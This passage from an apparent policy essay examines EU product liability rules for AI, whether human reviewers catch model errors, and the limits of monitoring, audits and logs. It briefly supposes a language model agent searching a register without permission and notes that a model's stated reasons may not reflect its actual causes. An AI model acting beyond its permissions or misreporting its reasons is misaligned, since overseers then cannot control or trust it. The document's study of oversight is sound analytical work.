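Under Article 9 she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it has, but only as far as disclosure is "necessary and proportionate". The court must consider trade secrets and can take measures to keep them confidential. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The provider can ask for relevant evidence from her too.

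Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with her but gives her several ways to lighten it.

| What she shows | What the court must presume |
|---|---|
| The provider failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect |
| The software breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The software is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
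| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Judges must apply these presumptions once the conditions are met, because the wording is "shall". The provider may rebut any of them.

The last row matters most for opaque AI, and it applies even if the provider has disclosed everything it was supposed to. As an example of excessive difficulty, the preamble gives a claimant who would have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty or describe which features of the system cause it.

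The lower standard could change the outcome of a case like hers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 patients like her suffer lung damage if sent home, compared with 4 if kept in hospital. Six of the 10 would have escaped it in hospital, so the chance that going home caused her injury is about 60%. National courts often require a high degree of probability, and 60% might well fall short. The directive doesn't define "likely", but 60% would seem to qualify.

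The presumption about missing evidence does not cover tests that were never run, because Article 9 applies to evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A provider that never tested its software on people with asthma has no results to withhold. A court can order it to compile a new document from evidence it already has, such as a breakdown of errors by diagnosis, but ordering new experiments on the model would arguably exceed that power. Without such experiments, the claimant would have to rely on the last row of the table or on an expert appointed under national law. The hospital may also hold useful records, but the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties.

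Article 11 allows a provider to argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science, although individual countries may exclude this defence. The poor state of interpretability research would seldom be enough to establish it, because a provider can discover many defects by testing. According to the preamble, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

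The directive doesn't help most of the people in the earlier examples. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves trigger liability. A refused borrower or a wrongly flagged claimant would usually have to seek compensation under the GDPR or national law.

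To fill part of this gap, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have applied similar rules on disclosure and presumptions to fault-based claims, but the Commission later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new legislation in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reported the same month, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that the European Parliament is divided on whether to bring the rules back.

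EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. Germany passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria will almost certainly be late, since *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that its parliament had no government bill five days before the deadline.

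### Safety costs of a weak duty and a strict one

A court that accepts a poor explanation as better than none could lead people to trust a system they should have stopped. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How Do I Fool You?"*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then showed law students different explanations of it. Some explanations left out race and gender and mentioned acceptable inputs correlated with them. These misleading explanations made participants nearly ten times as likely to trust the model, because they resembled what a lawyer would hope to find.

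A formal duty can also encourage explanations that satisfy the wording of the law and little else. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and a government form lists common ones. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that use complex algorithms not to pick the closest reason on the form if it wasn't the real one. A lender that cut someone's credit because of particular purchases, for example, would have to say more than "purchasing history". The warning shows that the regulator took the risk seriously, though not how common the practice was.

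Public registers of algorithms may have a similar effect. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers apply legal rules. The entry stresses that Avola makes no decisions automatically because a caseworker has the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", since caseworkers may feel they have to accept a result that looks like a neutral application of the law. The study did not measure whether caseworkers defer to Avola.

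An overly strict duty can keep a better system out of use. The best-known example is the pneumonia project that inspired the invented hospital. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and a logistic regression 0.77. The researchers still chose the logistic regression because they could not tell what the network had learned.

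They had good reason to worry. A separate model made of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. A system that used the rule to send such patients home would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive.

Testing on past records would not have caught this, because patients with asthma did die less often in those records. The network would have looked accurate until somebody used it, and then its decisions would have changed the outcomes it had learned to predict. An expert could still have exposed the problem if she had thought to add asthma to a patient's file and see whether the predicted risk fell.

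The loss of accuracy turned out to be avoidable. Caruana and colleagues later used an early relative of the explainable boosting machine on pneumonia data. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque method they tried, and a doctor could see the asthma effect and remove it. No law had forced the original researchers to give up the network, so the case is only an analogy for a legal duty. It suggests that a strict duty sacrifices the most accuracy when interpretable alternatives are poor, and that judges should be ready to revisit the duty as the alternatives improve.

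### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

When a deployer can't explain its model, it will usually offer human review instead. This is a real safeguard only if reviewers reject the model's mistakes more often than its correct recommendations. Their overall disagreement rate is a poor measure of whether they do.

Suppose two offices each review 5,000 flags like those in the benefits example, of which 3,500 are mistaken. Both reject 30% before an investigation starts.

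| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken flags rejected | 1,050 | 1,400 |
| Correct flags rejected | 450 | 100 |
| Needless investigations | 2,450 | 2,100 |
| Wrongly paid claims found | 1,050 | 1,400 |

Office A rejected flags no more accurately than if it had chosen them at random. Office B spares more innocent people and finds more wrongly paid claims. The two offices have the same override rate, so an authority can tell them apart only by investigating some of the claims whose flags its officials rejected.

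This is a problem for the evidence from American courts, much of which concerns how often judges follow a score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that several studies found frequent overrides. In a field trial with 1,891 cases, the tool had no clear effect. The review also cites a sentencing study in which a defendant's race, age and employment helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, so overrides can add bias as well as correct it.

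Laboratory results are mixed, and reviewers summarise them inconsistently. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to predict how defendants would behave before trial, with or without a risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make them more accurate. *Man and machine* reports that it did, but that they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. Both report that the score had an uneven racial effect in some circumstances.

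Human review can improve results overall and still be weak at catching the AI's errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether creditors' court papers met seven legal requirements. Reviewers with AI assistance did at least as well as those without it on all seven. On the requirement covering the date of the last payment and whether the claim was too old, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. But when the AI was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to catch slightly fewer of the problems than unassisted ones. The overall improvement matters more to an employer, but a court that accepts human review as protection against a faulty model should care more about how reviewers perform when the AI is wrong.

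*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) discusses work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Reviewers may therefore do worst when they are most needed. Evidence from child welfare is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave staff on a child-abuse hotline some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff had spoken to the callers and could look up other records, so they didn't have to judge the score by itself.

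Michigan did much worse with unemployment benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, its MiDAS system accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that the computer had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. Of roughly 31,000 accusations that involved staff, 44% were wrong, which is still far too many for accusations of fraud. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped.

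Most of these studies examine conditions that differ in important ways from those in a benefits office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight consists largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies that use artificial tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people's tendency to rely too much on automation seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for the result. A court therefore can't assume that reviewers in one office perform like those in a published experiment.

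It can ask for better working conditions for reviewers and a direct test of how well they catch the model's mistakes. The Dutch authority that fined Uber has argued in draft guidance that reviewers need real authority to overrule an algorithm, and must use it when warranted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, and making sure their careers don't suffer if they override the system and miss a speed target. The benefits authority could also add 100 old claims it knows are correct to its officials' normal work, marked as if the model had flagged them. If officials reject 30 of these flags, they probably catch between 20% and 40% of such mistakes. The authority should do the same with claims it knows were wrongly paid, because officials who reject every flag would otherwise get a perfect score.

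Even excellent reviewers see only the cases the model sends them, so they can't help a patient the software never marked as high-risk, and they won't find the 500 wrongly paid claims that the benefits model missed.

### What the other substitutes leave uncovered

A court can combine human review with other safeguards, which fail in different ways.

| Substitute | What it can catch | What it leaves uncovered |
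|---|---|---|
| Human review | Mistakes that show in the file | Cases the model never flagged |
| Error monitoring | A rising error rate | Early victims and small groups |
| Independent audit | The faults it was designed to find | Other faults and later changes |
| Logging | What the system received and did | Why it did it |
| Narrower use | Severe consequences of a mistake | The mistake itself |

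Monitoring works well for large changes, but overall totals can hide a change in a small group. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 people the benefits model flags belong to a small national minority, and an update raises the share of mistaken flags among them from 70% to 80%, causing 25 more needless investigations. Chance alone typically moves the number of mistaken flags among all 5,000 by about 32, so nobody would notice the increase in the total. Among the 250, chance moves it by only about 7, so the change would stand out. To see it, the authority has to count the group separately, which may require it to hold data on nationality that it would rather not have. Investigators will also have visited the 25 people by the time the authority sees the figures.

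Audits can find problems that a deployer has overlooked or ignored, as Rotterdam's audit office did with the city's welfare model. But a legal duty to commission an audit doesn't guarantee much. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The required audit also compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes, but doesn't test whether it selects good employees.

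Logs are easy to keep and can be decisive after an accident, particularly for an agent that takes many steps. If the invented authority's language model searched a register without permission, the log could show when it did so and what it found, but not reliably why, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused it to act. A log also helps only if someone reads it. In many of the Horizon prosecutions, the Post Office did not obtain the detailed transaction records that might have shown the software was at fault.

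Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if a product lacks the means to keep logs that the law requires. But the AI Act's main logging duty for high-risk AI systems has been postponed. Until it applies, a provider that keeps no logs may avoid this presumption unless another law requires them.

Narrowing the model's use is the substitute that depends least on understanding the model. Instead of sending investigators to the people the model flags, the authority could write to them and ask them to check their details. A letter interferes much less than a home visit, so under Alexy's formula weaker evidence would justify it. Some people would correct an honest mistake, and a claimant with an outdated second address could deal with it in a few minutes. Fraudsters would probably ignore the letter or lie, so the authority would recover less money.

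The restriction has to last, because a flag that starts as a reason to send a letter can remain on file and later count against the person in a real investigation. The German Constitutional Court judged police software powers by what the law allowed, which suggests a remedy. If the authority wants a court to treat its model as a way of choosing whom to write to, the rules should forbid any other use and require the authority to delete the flags afterwards.
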